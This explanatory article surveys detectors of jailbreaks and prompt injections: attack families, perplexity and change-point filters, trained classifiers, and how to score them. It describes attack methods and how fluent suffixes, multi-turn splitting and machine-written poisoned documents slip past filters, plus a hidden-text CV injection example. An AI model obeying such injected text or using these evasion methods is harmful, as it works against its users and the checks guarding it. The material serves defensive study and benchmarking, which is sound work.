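# Statistical, Trained and LLM-Based Detectors of Adversarial Inputs: How They Work and How to Compare Them

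## Adversarial inputs, detectors and how detection is scored

A large language model reads text and generates more, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and companies build them into products that read email, screen job applications or operate software. An adversarial input is text crafted to make a model act against its developer's or user's intentions. Training has not eliminated these attacks, so many companies also use a detector, a separate program that checks each input before it reaches the model and either passes it on or blocks it. Some detectors measure how improbable a text is, some are trained on labelled examples of past attacks, and some are general language models given written instructions to look for attacks.

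### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the main attack families

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, who wants content that the model's developer trained it to withhold. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term in much this way, as a direct attack by the user on the restrictions placed on a model's output. In a prompt injection the attacker slips instructions into text that the model should treat as mere data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has put hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model obeys. The recruiter did nothing wrong and is the one who suffers, which is typical: as NIST points out, a third party usually mounts this kind of attack, and the victim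 is often the system's own user. (NIST calls it *indirect* prompt injection, and also speaks of direct prompt injection where a user's instructions compete with the developer's.)

The two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses. A database engine processes commands and stored data differently, so a programmer can keep them apart, but a language model predicts the next token from everything in its input, with no such division. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running, although recorded incidents are still fairly few.

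Jailbreaks written by hand rely on gaps in safety training, and NIST sorts them into two types. The first type makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to avoid harm. The second puts the request into a form that the model understands but that its safety training didn't cover.

NIST and Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks, between them describe the main attack families, that is, groups of adversarial inputs made by the same method:

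- Optimised suffixes: an automated search finds a string which, appended to a request, makes a refusal less likely. The best-known method, GCG, tends to produce gibberish.
- Fluent rewrites: an attacking model rephrases a request again and again, guided by the target's replies and a judge's verdicts. PAIR is the usual example.
- Role-play templates: a ready-made text asks the model to adopt a persona that has no rules.
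- Encodings and other obfuscation: the request arrives in a cipher, in altered spelling or in pieces.
- Low-resource languages: the attacker translates the request into a language, such as Zulu, in which safety training is thin.
- Instructions hidden in documents: a web page, email or file carries commands for whatever model reads it later.

These families overlap. For example, a planted document can contain a role-play template or an encoded command. Automated attacks can also look very different from one another. GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter are all automated, but the latter two were designed to produce readable text, which makes them harder to catch with filters that look for gibberish. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. Other attacks unfold over several turns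 of conversation, each harmless when read alone, so a detector that sees one message at a time has little evidence of the attack.

### Scores, thresholds and counts

Almost any detector can be described as assigning each input x a score s(x), where higher means more suspicious, and flagging x if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. A detector that answers only yes or no fits this description with a score of 1 or 0. Testers commonly choose τ so that the detector flags only a set share of a sample of benign inputs.

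Suppose a tester runs a detector on 100 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, and counts what happens:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 80/100, or 0.80. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags: 50/1,000, or 0.05. Together these two numbers make up the detector's operating point. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks, 80/130 or about 0.62. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean:

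F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.70

Precision and F1 depend on the proportion of attacks in the test set. Suppose the number of benign inputs rises from 1,000 to 10,000 while the detector, the threshold and the attacks stay the same. TPR and FPR don't change, but the detector now flags 500 benign inputs instead of 50, so precision falls to 0.14 and F1 to 0.24.

Published test sets differ enough in their share of attacks to change a detector's F1. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026), a study from Singapore's government technology agency, uses 159 attacks and 770 benign prompts. A detector with the operating point in the table would have an F1 of about 0.86 on the first mix and 0.78 on the second, even though its true and false positive rates are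 the same on both.

These figures all describe performance at a single threshold, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes how well a detector ranks attacks above benign inputs across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every benign input has an AUROC of 1.

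The table yields an AUROC if the yes-or-no verdicts serve as scores. There are 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of an attack and a benign input. The detector flagged only the attack in 80 × 950 = 76,000 pairs. It gave both inputs the same verdict in another 23,000, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (76,000 + 11,500)/100,000 = 0.875. For any detector with only two possible outputs, AUROC equals (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. Finer scores would break the ties and could raise or lower the AUROC.

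A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at a practical threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called MTK on twelve jailbreak families. With Llama-3-8B as the protected model, MTK reached an AUROC of 0.918 against one family of optimised suffixes, but it caught only 0.2% of those attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts.

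A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a low FPR. If every attack in a family outscores 92% of benign inputs and falls below the remaining 8%, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of benign inputs will miss all of the attacks. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, so it cannot show this. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore want testers to report the TPR for each family at a stated low FPR, and to keep AUROC as a supplement.

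An attack that the detector misses can still fail, because the protected model may refuse it. Wang and colleagues therefore separate two measures: the share of attacks that get past the detector (1 − TPR for a detector that reads inputs) and the share that end in a harmful response. TPR measures only the detector, while the second share also depends on the protected model and on whoever judges the response. That judgement is unreliable. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 responses that an automated judge had marked harmful, only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm.

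### Where the decision rule comes from

The most useful way to sort detectors is by the source of the rule that turns a text into a score.

A statistical filter derives its rule from ordinary text, so it needs no examples of attacks. The standard one computes perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the tokens of an input, and flags inputs above a threshold. A trained classifier learns its rule from examples that people or programs have labelled as attacks or as benign. Meta's Prompt Guard, for example, is a small model that reads a text and outputs a probability. An LLM auditor is a general language model that gets its rule from written instructions. Le and colleagues built one for Singapore's public-service chatbots, with a long prompt instructing the model to ignore any fictional or academic framing, identify the request's real aim, criticise its first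 verdict and then give a final one. Its operators change the rule by editing the prompt.

Sorting detectors by source suggests where each is likely to fail. A statistical filter will probably miss attacks that resemble ordinary prose, a classifier those unlike its training examples, and an auditor those that its instructions do not cover or its model cannot decipher. Sorting also helps a tester decide what to exclude from the test. A classifier's results on attack families in its training data are weak evidence of how it will do on new attacks, whereas a perplexity filter has no training attacks to exclude.

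Wang and colleagues sort defences differently, into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based. Their scheme groups perplexity filters with small trained classifiers, and groups Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to output safety verdicts, with general models that only follow a prompt. This makes sense for comparing memory use and delay, since a large model is slow whether its rule comes from training or a prompt. It is less useful for comparing which attacks detectors can catch, because it groups some detectors that behave differently and separates others that behave alike. Llama Guard and other guard models learned their rule from labelled data, so they count as trained classifiers, whatever their size.

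OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is best treated as a hybrid of trained and LLM-based detectors, with its results credited to neither group. It is a specialised safety model, but it judges each input against a policy that the developer writes. Le and colleagues list it with the fine-tuned models rather than with their general-purpose judges. Lists of forbidden phrases belong to none of the three paradigms. David C warns against relying on them because there are endless ways to word the same instruction.

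Detectors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, can be trained or statistical. A linear probe is a trained classifier, and Tehabsim and colleagues fitted theirs to the activations of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. GradSafe compares the gradients that an input produces in the model (how the model's parameters would shift in response to it) with those of a few safe and unsafe reference prompts. It fits very little, but it counts as trained because its rule comes from labelled examples. The detector of Alshaalan and Rodrigues is statistical. It tracks how uncertain the model is about each next token and raises an alarm when that uncertainty stays above its usual level for long enough. Its score uses no labelled attacks, although the researchers used some to choose the threshold.

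MTK is not purely statistical, because its results depend strongly on labelled examples. Its last step is a statistical test for anomalies, which flags inputs whose internal pattern departs from that of benign text. But MTK computes that pattern by measuring each input against 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with ones shaped like the suffix attacks that MTK had been missing on Llama-3. On suffix attacks kept out of the new references, MTK's TPR rose from 0.002 to 1.000, while its average TPR over the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727.

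### Why published results are hard to compare

Perplexity has no upper limit and a classifier typically returns a probability, but an auditor returns words, which can be converted to numbers in more than one way. Le and colleagues ask their auditor for a verdict and a confidence of low, medium or high, then map the six combinations to scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Six scores allow only five thresholds that separate anything, and quite possibly none of them gives an FPR of exactly 1%. Qwen3Guard, a guard model, has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. In *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of 33 detectors from 17 developers, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran it in a strict mode that counts the middle label as harmful. They left out cases where a general model gave no verdict, and counted requests blocked by the model's provider as flagged.

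Testers also tune detectors on different data, or not at all. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold that maximised F1 on one part of their benchmark, then tested on another part containing the same attack families. Le and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to every detector. Prompt Guard caught 16% of their attacks at that threshold, but we can't tell from this figure alone whether it ranked the attacks badly or 0.5 was too high for it.

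Benchmarks also differ in the attacks they include. Wang and colleagues complain of "siloed innovation", in which each team builds a defence for its own scenario and its own kind of attack, and the tests tend to be equally narrow. All 1,012 attacks in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's benchmark are optimised suffixes, the kind their detector was designed to find. All 159 attacks in the Singapore test came from PAIR, which generates fluent prose. Waibl and colleagues used only fixed patterns. They deliberately avoided both suffix optimisation and PAIR-style search, arguing that the resulting attacks are tied to the model the search targeted. These three careful studies from the same year share almost no attack methods, so a detector's rank in one is weak evidence of its rank in another.

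Commercial interest adds to the problem. Waibl and colleagues note that one public index of 24 detectors comes from a vendor whose own products rank first in most of the index's categories. Testers also disagree on what counts as an attack. BELLS-O labels a harmless request in a jailbreak's wording as benign, so a detector that flags the request because of its wording gets a false positive, while another test would count the same flag as a correct detection.

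## Statistical filters: flagging text that is improbable

Statistical filters are based on the assumption that attacks look stranger than ordinary messages. This was true of the first optimised suffixes, and a very simple filter caught nearly all of them. Attackers then moved to methods that produce readable text, and much of the later work on these filters is aimed at detecting the attacks that the simple filter misses.

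### Perplexity

A language model gives every token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text:

P(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The product shrinks with every token, so it makes any long text look improbable. To compare texts of different lengths, take the logarithm, average it over the t tokens, reverse the sign and undo the logarithm:

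PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

This measure is called perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

Here are two four-word strings with invented probabilities, counting each word as one token:

| String | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please send the report | 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.0004 | 7.1 |
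| Please teapot seven although | 0.05, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.001 | 0.000000000001 | 1,000 |

The perplexity of a four-token string is the fourth root of one over the product of its token probabilities. Any threshold between 7.1 and 1,000 would let the first string through and flag the second.

The language model GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045, according to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024). The extra letter raises the score more than sevenfold because a four-word text has few other tokens to offset it. Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) lists this as one drawback of the measure, because scores from different models can't be compared and a threshold tuned for one model doesn't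 work for another.

### The first filters

Researchers first proposed using perplexity against jailbreaks in the summer of 2023, soon after GCG was published. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. After the researchers excluded prompts that still contained GCG's starting string of exclamation marks, all the remaining prompts exceeded 200.

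They then scored about 175,000 benign prompts from seven collections, and some scored ten times higher than the attacks. The high scores came mostly from short messages, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English. Some one-word replies, such as "yes" or "continue", had no score because they consist of a single token and the calculation needs a preceding one.

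The best single threshold turned out to be 997. It gave an F2 score of 87.2%, where F2 is a relative of F1 that counts recall more heavily than precision. Alon and Kamfonas improved on this by training a small decision-tree classifier on two numbers, the perplexity of a prompt and its length in tokens. A GCG prompt is a full request with a long suffix attached, so it is both strange and fairly long, whereas the strangest benign prompts were mostly very short. The two numbers together separate cases that perplexity alone confuses, and F2 rose to 94.2%. (Because it learned from labelled attacks, this second version is really a trained classifier that takes a statistical score as input.)

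The classifier detected 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in its test set but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

### How a long prompt hides a short suffix

Perplexity is an average over the whole text, so an attack raises it less when more ordinary text surrounds the attack. For example, a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 1,000 might be attached to a request with a perplexity of 20. The logarithm of the combined perplexity is the average of the two logarithms, weighted by length. The whole prompt therefore has a perplexity of about 141 if the request is also 20 tokens long, but only about 24 if the request is 380 tokens long, which is barely above that of the request alone.

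*Someone Hid It* (2026) gives a real example from an attack on a search system, in which ten added tokens make a document harder to find. The tokens raised the perplexity of every attacked document. But each of the four collections held between 50,000 and 62,000 documents, and only 2.7% to 11.4% of the attacked documents had higher perplexity than the hundredth-highest original in their collection. None exceeded the highest. A threshold set at the hundredth-highest original is strict, with an FPR of about 0.2%, and a looser one would have caught more attacked documents. Still, the natural variation between documents mostly hid the increase in perplexity.

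Windowed perplexity avoids the dilution by cutting the text into short windows, scoring each one separately and keeping the highest score. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with windows of ten tokens. In the example above, at least one window falls entirely inside the 20-token suffix and scores around 1,000, however long the request is.

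Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest score among harmful requests with no suffix attached, so the filter was designed to flag improbable text regardless of whether its content was harmful. On five models, the windowed version caught every GCG attack. It also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the scoring model, compared with about 6% for perplexity over the whole prompt. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject one benign request in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

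The choice of window is a compromise. A window dilutes the score again if it is longer than the suffix or straddles the boundary between request and suffix. In the example, a 20-token window that is half request and half suffix would score 141. With a one-token window, a single rare surname can trigger the filter. At any window length, long benign texts are more likely to be flagged because they contain more windows that could score high. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* drops fixed windows and scores each token using its own probability and its neighbours.

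By then attackers had adapted too. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* describes perplexity as "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy". A readable suffix, such as one from AutoDAN, may not contain any ten-token stretch that looks improbable. Windowed perplexity is still a common baseline, however. Tehabsim and colleagues ran it on their twelve jailbreak families, and the discussion of thresholds covers their results.

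### Looking for a lasting change

A fluent suffix might still be detectable if it makes many tokens slightly unusual, even though none is very unusual. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore built a detector that detects a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty. Statisticians call this approach change-point detection, and factories have long used it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

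The detector doesn't use the probability of the token that actually appears. It uses next-token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its prediction before it sees that token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is low after "The capital of France is", because nearly all the probability falls on one word, and high after "My favourite", because many words could follow. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reason that high entropy helps an attacker because many tokens are plausible, so the search can pick an effective one without making the text unnatural.

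Whether an entropy is high depends on the model and the product, so the detector takes a baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every user's message. Suppose the tokens in a very short system prompt have entropies of 1.4, 1.73, 2.0, 2.27 and 3.1. The median is 2.0. The distances from the median are 0.6, 0.27, 0, 0.27 and 1.1, and their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 0.27. Multiplying by 1.4826, a constant that makes this figure comparable with a standard deviation, gives 0.40. The detector uses medians because one or two extreme tokens hardly affect them.

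The detector then converts the entropy of each token in the user's message into a standardised value, Z = (H − 2.0)/0.40, and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), starting from W₀ = 0

This recursion is the CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The slack k is an amount subtracted at every step to damp small fluctuations, and the main experiments set it to 0. The detector raises an alarm as soon as W reaches a threshold h. Here is an invented eight-token message in which the suffix begins at token 4, with h = 4:

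| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy H | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Standardised Z | −0.5 | 2.0 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Running total W | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Token 2, in the harmless part of the message, has the highest entropy, so a threshold on single tokens would flag the wrong place or nothing. The running total, W, also rises at token 2 but returns to zero at token 3. From token 4 onwards the values are modest and mostly positive. W dips at token 6 but stays above zero, and it passes 4 at token 8, which triggers the alarm. The detector then estimates that the suffix began just after the last token at which W was zero. This gives token 4, which is correct.

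Detection depends heavily on the slack. With k = 0.5, the total for the same message never rises above 2.0, so the filter misses the attack.

For measures such as AUROC, which need a score and not just an alarm, the detector uses the highest value that W reaches. (A developer can also use this score to decide which prompts a slower guard model should read.)

### How well the change-point detector works

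Alshaalan and Rodrigues deliberately made their test hard for perplexity-based detection. Their 1,012 attacks came from GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and two other suffix methods, BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA. For each of six models, they picked 1,012 benign prompts from a multilingual question set and a general instruction set so that the distribution of perplexities matched that of the three attack families designed to be fluent. Perplexity over the whole prompt had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models, which is no better than guessing. This result follows from the matching, so it is weak evidence of how perplexity would perform on ordinary traffic.

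The windowed filter and the change-point detector both did better:

| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Change-point, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Change-point, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
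| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

A detector that flags everything scores an F1 of 0.67 on a test set that is half attacks, so even 0.82 is less impressive than it sounds. The windowed figures use the best of five window sizes for each model, which favours the older method, but the change-point detector still matched or beat that method's F1 on every model. The change-point detector's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.11 across the five rounds of testing. On every model except LLaMA-2-7B, that is about as large as its lead or larger, so the size of the lead on those five models is uncertain.

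The detector also located attacks better than windowed perplexity did. On LLaMA-2-7B, with thresholds set for the best F1, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which it flagged text only inside the suffix. The rest were benign. For windowed perplexity, the share of flagged prompts that were correctly located attacks was between 17% and 46%, depending on the window, because it often flagged benign prompts or windows that began before the suffix.

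An ablation, in which the researchers swapped out one part of the detector at a time, shows where the improvement comes from. On LLaMA-2-7B they combined two signals (entropy, and the negative log-probability that goes into perplexity) with two ways of using them (the running total, and a threshold on single tokens):

| F1 on LLaMA-2-7B | Negative log-probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running total (CUSUM) | 0.874 | 0.818 |
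| Single-token threshold | 0.734 | 0.699 |

The running total adds 12 to 14 points whether the signal is entropy or perplexity. Entropy, the newer signal, does about 6 points worse than perplexity, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept it because the system prompt gives them a natural baseline for entropy but not for perplexity. It seems that the token probabilities in a fluent suffix still carried useful evidence, and that averaging them or looking for peaks wasted much of it.

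The change-point detector's least encouraging results are in an appendix, where the researchers left out one attack family at a time, tuned the threshold on the others and tested on the missing one. With the slack k at 0, its average F1 was 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47 in three versions of this test, against 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48 for the best windowed filter. Part of the fall from around 0.8 reflects the smaller share of attacks. A detector with a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.20 would drop from an F1 of 0.82 to 0.59 if only the number of attacks changed, from 1,012 to 200. But that affects both methods alike, so it can't explain why the change-point detector lost its lead. The comparison again favours windowed perplexity, which gets its best window for each model and family. With k = −0.5, a setting outside the classical CUSUM rule, the change-point detector was ahead by 0.02 or 0.03. The paper's conclusion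 that held-out families show "the same qualitative trend" holds only for that setting. These results give little reason to expect the change-point detector to beat a well-chosen window on an unfamiliar kind of suffix.

The slack affects the main results as well. Raising k to 0.5 put the detector behind windowed perplexity on both Vicuna models.

When the researchers replaced the benign prompts with ones that had higher perplexity than the attacks, windowed perplexity's average F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while the change-point detector's stayed at about 0.82. This favours the change-point detector for products whose users send code or write in many languages.

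Message length may have skewed the test. The researchers matched benign prompts to attacks on perplexity but not on length, and a running total with no slack tends to reach higher values in longer messages, even benign ones. If the attacks were generally longer, that may explain some of the detector's success. The position of the alarms doesn't rule this out, because the suffix is also the end of the message.

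The detector needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The paper tests it only on suffixes attached to a user's message. It leaves attacks at the start of a message or inside retrieved documents to future work.

### Fluent attacks

All of these filters can detect an attack only if some of its text is hard for the model to predict. A role-play or a persuasive story may contain no such text, as the 23 missed jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's test suggest.

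Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested this on newer models. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and ran them on six open-weight models against several defences, including a perplexity filter. Testing each prompt on each model at five thresholds produced 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

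The evidence is narrower than the number 3,000 suggests, because the same 100 prompts recur throughout. The team also used a non-standard filter, which computed a token ratio over ten-token windows and compared it with thresholds between 2 and 10, so the result doesn't directly show how a cut-off near 1,000 would perform. They didn't measure how often the filter flagged benign prompts. They argue that no threshold could work because the attacks score at or below the benign range, but the absence of flags isn't enough by itself to show this. The paper also describes another 803 records as filtered by the token-ratio heuristic "without any above-threshold signal", which is hard to reconcile with a filter that did nothing.

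The count of 346 successes is even less certain, because it comes from an automated judge, Llama Guard 3, and three people checked only a subset of its labels. A filter that blocks nothing should leave the success rate unchanged, yet the rate was 11.5% with the filter and 13.3% without it. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the rates were 11% and 24%. Random variation in the models' answers, errors by the judge or those 803 records could explain these differences. None of this casts doubt on the main finding, which agrees with the earlier one and is what the definition of perplexity would suggest. The attackers weren't trying to avoid a filter, since they used prompts already in circulation.

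The same audit shows that adding up scores across turns doesn't help when the scores don't change in response to an attack. Pratap and colleagues applied the CUSUM rule to whole conversations, adding up a harmfulness score for each turn from either a keyword list or a language model. The attacks split a harmful goal into four innocent-looking turns. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and 15.1% of those that did not.

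Poisoned documents can be even harder to flag. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack on question-answering systems that retrieve documents before they reply. The attacker plants a document that makes a question look contested or unresolved, and the system responds with fluent text that never commits to an answer. A language model writes the planted document, so the attacker gets ordinary-looking prose without searching for it.

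The researchers compared the perplexity of planted and clean documents under Llama-2-7B, using three sets of questions:

| Question set | Clean documents | Planted documents | Mean perplexity, clean | Mean perplexity, planted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 495 | 275 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA (several-step questions) | 477 | 236 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
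| FiQA (finance) | 488 | 275 | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On general facts the filter was close to guessing. On HotpotQA it had some success, though Zhang and colleagues found that any threshold strict enough to catch the attacks also flagged many legitimate documents. (The two means nearly coincide there, but AUROC depends on ranks, and a few very high scores can raise a mean without changing many ranks.)

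On the financial questions, the filter's AUROC was 0.197, which means that in about 80% of pairs of one clean and one planted document, the clean one had the higher perplexity. A filter set to flag improbable text would therefore have removed genuine financial advice and kept the attacks. People wrote the clean documents in varied styles, while the planted ones had the regularity typical of machine-written prose.

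Reversing the rule to flag documents that are too predictable would raise the AUROC of 0.197 to 0.803 but give only 0.240 on HotpotQA, and an operator can't know in advance which rule will suit a new collection. Zhang and colleagues add that on FiQA the reversed rule would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. Their samples are small, with 100 questions per set before exclusions, and they scored only whole documents, so they didn't test whether scoring windows or using a change-point test would work better. A change-point test would have no suffix to find, however, because the attacking model wrote the planted documents from beginning to end.

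## Trained classifiers: learning from labelled attacks

Role-play jailbreaks tend to pass perplexity filters, but they usually resemble one another. Trained classifiers use this resemblance by having an algorithm learn what separates labelled attacks from labelled benign texts. The weakness is that the algorithm can learn any difference between the two groups, including differences that have nothing to do with attacks.

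### How training works

A program first turns each text into numbers, called features. One old and simple scheme is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives each word in a text this value:

(uses of the word in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

The logarithm is zero for a word that occurs in every text, and it grows as the word gets rarer. For example, if "ignore" occurs in 50 of 1,000 training texts and "instructions" in 100, one use of "ignore" has a weight of log 20 ≈ 3.0 and one use of "instructions" has a weight of log 10 ≈ 2.3.

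The classifier multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

z = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, and s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose b is −2, the weight of "ignore" is 1.0, the weight of "instructions" is 0.5 and every other weight is 0. The text "Ignore the instructions" then has z = −2 + 3.0 + 1.15 = 2.15 and a score of 0.90.

A loss function measures how far the score is from the label y, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign text. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

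L = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

Here the loss is 0.11 if the label is "attack" and 2.26 if it is "benign". Training shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For this classifier, that means subtracting η(s − y)xⱼ from each weight wⱼ, where η is a small step size. If the label is "benign" and η is 0.1, the weight of "ignore" drops from 1.0 to 0.73. The algorithm goes through the training set repeatedly until the average loss stops falling. Developers then choose a threshold, preferably on texts kept out of training.

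Larger classifiers have different features and far more weights, but most of them minimise this loss or a close relative of it.

### From word counts to activations

The smallest practical designs work much like the example. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,000 to 20,000 TF-IDF features for words, pairs of words or short runs of characters, plus eight simple measurements such as length and the share of punctuation. A linear model gives each feature one weight. A tree model such as LightGBM adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so it can learn that one word matters only alongside another. These models run quickly on an ordinary processor, but their features don't capture when two different words mean the same thing.

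Embeddings address that problem. They are vectors from a pre-trained model, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, computed them for 467,057 prompts, of which 23.5% were attacks. They got their best results from a random forest, another tree model, with precision and recall of 0.867 and an AUROC of 0.764. These figures can't all describe the detection of attacks, because at that share of attacks, the precision and recall would imply an AUROC of at least 0.83. The precision and recall are probably averages over both classes, which would make the detector much weaker than they suggest.

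Fine-tuned encoders learn their own features. An encoder is a language model that turns a whole text into a vector, and fine-tuning adjusts its weights together with those of a small scoring layer on top. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuned BERT encoder caught 98% of jailbreaks, compared with 93% for LightGBM on TF-IDF features. LightGBM caught only 78% when it used vectors from a BERT encoder that had not been fine-tuned.

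Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is an encoder in two sizes, with 22 million and 86 million parameters. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's model page for their AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.998 on English jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2 looks weaker in an outside test, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), where it caught 48.5% of jailbreaks while flagging 0.4% of benign texts. Encoders of this kind also tend to read only about 512 tokens at a time, far fewer than the models they protect.

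Guard models such as Llama Guard are larger still. They write their verdicts as text, and training applies the loss to the words of those verdicts. An operator can use the probability of the word "unsafe" as a score. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in two variants and in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, one variant writes a label and a category of harm, and for responses it also reports whether the model refused. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the other variant has two scoring layers instead of a written verdict. One classifies the user's prompt, and the other classifies each token of the response as it appears, so that an operator can stop an answer before it is complete.

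What these models detect depends on what their labels mean. In Fomin's test, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, because its labels concern harmful content. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built to spot attack techniques, caught 36.7% of the harmful requests.

A probe has few weights of its own and uses the activations of a large language model as its features. Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B and fitted a linear classifier to the 4,096 final-layer activations at the last token of the user's message. If the activations come from the protected model, the probe adds very little computation, because the model produces them anyway. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals.

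Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced detectors trained on synthetic examples, which language models generate from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, but an updated version brought the increase in refusals down to 0.38%. The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), combines probes with larger classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that it refused 0.05% of production traffic and used one-fortieth of the compute of their baseline classifier.

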